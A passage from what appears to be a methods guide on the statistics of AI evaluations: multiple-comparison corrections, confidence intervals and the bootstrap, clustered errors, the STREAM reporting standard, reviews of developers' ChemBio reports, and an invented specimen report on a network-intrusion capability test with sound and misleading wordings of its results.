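| 1 | 5% |

If five scores are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed 25%, however the scores are correlated. Evaluators who want to test all five can therefore use the 1% level for each, which keeps that chance to at most 5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 1.25%, then 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

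When scores are highly correlated, both methods are stricter than necessary. Dong and colleagues sorted agents into tiers with a test that takes the correlations from the data. They repeatedly shuffled the agents' labels within each task, which removes any real difference, and recorded the largest difference each time. They counted an observed difference as real only if it exceeded what shuffling usually produced. An evaluator can apply the same test to five scores by shuffling two models' labels within each task and recomputing all five scores after each shuffle.

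A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison that could have been made. In simulations with ten equally good agents, the shuffling test falsely split them into different tiers 3% to 6% of the time. Holm's method, applied only to the comparisons that Dong and colleagues would have made while working down the ranking, did so 11% to 24% of the time. Those comparisons were not a fair sample, because the ranking had already placed the luckiest agent at the top of each tier.

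A simpler method is to name one primary score before the run and test only that score at the 5% level. Evaluators can still publish the other scores as exploratory if they list all of them and don't claim a detection from any. If an exploratory score suggests an unexpected capability, they can make it the primary score of a new evaluation with new runs, since retesting it on the stored runs would reproduce any chance result.

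Evaluators can also set a rule for combining several results. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer moves a model to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions. If each condition independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule gives a false alarm in about one in 860 evaluations, compared with 23% of evaluations if one condition is enough. But the rule also misses more dangerous models. If each condition independently detects a dangerous model half the time, requiring three conditions detects it 50% of the time, while requiring only one detects it 97% of the time. When screening for danger, the higher detection rate may justify the 23% false-alarm rate, as long as the evaluators chose the rule beforehand.

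### Carry the uncertainty through the transformation

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger set, and recommends publishing a standard error and the number of questions with every score. For the arithmetic test with 124 correct answers out of 200, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 62%, from 55.3% to 68.7%.

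If the published score is a strictly increasing function of the average, evaluators can apply the function to both ends of this interval. The new interval contains the transformed true average exactly when the old one contains the true average, so it is just as reliable. For example, correcting for a chance level of 25% gives a score of 49%, with an interval from 40% to 58%. A strictly decreasing function also works, but the endpoints swap.

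Transforming the endpoints matters most when the function curves sharply. Suppose a customer wants to know how often the model would answer ten randomly drawn questions correctly in a row. The estimate is 0.62¹⁰, or 0.84%, and the transformed endpoints are 0.27% and 2.4%. The common shortcut of multiplying the standard error by the slope of the function gives an interval from −0.07% to 1.75%, which includes impossible negative values and leaves out plausible values above 1.75%. A checklist for authors reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range.

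An evaluator should compare the pass mark with the whole interval. If the score is 62% and the interval runs from 55.3% to 68.7%, the result passes a mark of 50% because the whole interval is above it. With a pass mark of 60%, the evaluator should call the result undecided, even though the score is above the mark, because the interval includes values below it.

Transforming the endpoints gives the wrong interval if the evaluator transformed each item before averaging. For a simple average of transformed item scores, such as log-runtimes, the evaluator can compute the standard error directly from those scores. The standard error formula has to suit the type of score. Miller points out that the Llama 3 developers also used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on fractional scores, which tends to make intervals too wide.

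For more complicated scores, such as a median or a time horizon, evaluators can use a bootstrap over items:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all attempts at an item together.
2. Recompute the whole score from those items, including any clipping or curve fitting.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

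Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages on large tests. The bootstrap and the usual standard error both fail when a model never succeeds. For example, every resample of 50 failures contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, close to the 6% from the 3/n rule.

Related questions need to be grouped in either method. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%, so evaluators have to measure the effect on each test. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions.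 In a bootstrap, evaluators should draw whole passages or problems instead of single questions.

Researchers also need to say which questions a score is about. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, summarises a publication that separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. The two need different intervals. Suppose the difficulty of 200 questions varies so widely that a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

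| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.5 | 2.2 |

More attempts can reduce the first error almost to zero, but the second can't fall below 2.0 without more questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without any firm evidence that they differ on similar questions.

NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI system. On results from 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods. This gain depends on additional assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to disclose and check. A mixed model can also separate inconsistency on single questions from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks,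 but their answers to each question were more consistent on the task about simple tables than on the one about logical fallacies.

A report of no difference should give the smallest difference the evaluation could reliably detect. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points with one attempt per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

### What STREAM requires, and what developers publish

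McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer marks each of its 28 criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Several criteria concern scoring. Developers should state the number of items, the answer format, any weights, and any departure from the test designers' recommended scoring. They should justify their choice of summary statistic, and give an interval and the number of runs. They should also say which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether they set those thresholds before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

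McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most useful statistics, because a single dangerous answer can matter. The maximum is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because it tends to rise as runs are added. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a mean of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points, as in one of their invented examples, the best of ten runs averages about 60% and the best of 100 about 68%.

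None of the 28 criteria requires developers to report results under a second scoring rule or release item-level outputs, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still leave readers unable to re-score the test. The standard also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it fully.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. Counting only the best report for each of 23 criteria, the researchers judged eight criteria fully satisfied and another eight partially satisfied. No report gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

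One of their cases shows why a report should state any departure from a test's recommended scoring. OpenAI ran a virology test on o3 and its older model o1 using questions with a single correct option, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement, although the question sets also differed slightly.

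Only the Gemini report gave intervals for this test, but it left out human scores, which the other two reports included. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Gemini's results on six tests and found that the model beat the experts on three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder format than Gemini did, so the comparison favours the model.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. Dong and colleagues surveyed 57 flagship model cards (the reports that accompany new models) that seven laboratories published between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of a card's results on agent tasks used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and test software as the laboratory's previous flagship, and could therefore be compared with it. Dong and colleagues use the survey only as motivation and give no details of its method, so the figure is approximate. Laboratories can also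 have good reasons to change a test, for example if its questions have leaked into training data.

A laboratory that changes a test can still compare new scores with old ones by running some older models on the new version. Dong and colleagues tried this by splitting the programming contests in ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" one. Re-running three reference agents linked the two halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

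### A specimen report

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an agent can break into a company network without human help. The developer will add safeguards unless the test shows that the agent rarely succeeds. A short report of this invented evaluation could read:

> The agent made one attempt at each of 50 separately designed networks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. A program ran ten equally weighted checks on each network. Before the run, the evaluators chose the share of attempts that pass all ten checks as the primary score. They agreed with the developer to waive the safeguards only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on that share was below 10%. The agent passed all ten checks in 0 of 50 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% if the networks are treated as a random sample of their kind. It passed 200 of 500 checks, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 47% from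 variation between networks. An agent that does nothing passed 75 checks, or 15%. The difference is 25 points, with an interval of 19 to 31. Of the 425 checks that the inactive agent failed, the tested agent passed 131. In two exploratory counts with lower pass marks, the agent passed at least five checks on 19 networks and at least nine on 3. Two evaluators read the full records of those 3 attempts and found no grading errors. The scoring program and the result of every check are public. A government AI safety institute holds the network files and the agent's transcripts, which could help attackers.

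The interval for the mean share is calculated with each network as one observation. Treating the 500 checks as independent would give 36% to 44%, which is too narrow because checks on the same network are related. Because most networks earned partial credit, applying the formula for right-or-wrong scores to the 50 networks would give an interval that is too wide, 26% to 54%.

The number of attempts matters as much as the fact that none succeeded. With only 20 attempts, the upper bound would have been 14%, and the developer would have had to add the safeguards. An agent that never succeeds needs at least 29 attempts to bring the bound below 10%.

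The same results can support sound or misleading statements:

| Claim | Misleading wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| No capability | "The agent cannot break into company networks." | "The agent completed none of 50 attempts. With this software and budget, the result is compatible with a completion rate of up to 5.8%." |
| Partial capability | "The agent is 40% of the way to breaking into a network." | "The agent passed 40% of the checks, compared with 15% for an agent that does nothing, but never completed an attack." |
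| Below the action threshold | "The agent scored 0%, far below the 10% threshold, so it is safe." | "The upper bound of 5.8% is below the 10% limit set before the run. The test did not cover an agent that works with a skilled person." |

The phrase "40% of the way" is wrong because the remaining checks may be much harder than the ones the agent passed, and an agent that did nothing would already be 15% of the way. The word "safe" is also justified only if 10% was a sensible limit. An agent with a true completion rate of 2% would fail all 50 attempts 36% of the time, yet an attacker who used it 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who expects repeated attacks would need to set a lower limit and run more attempts to test it.
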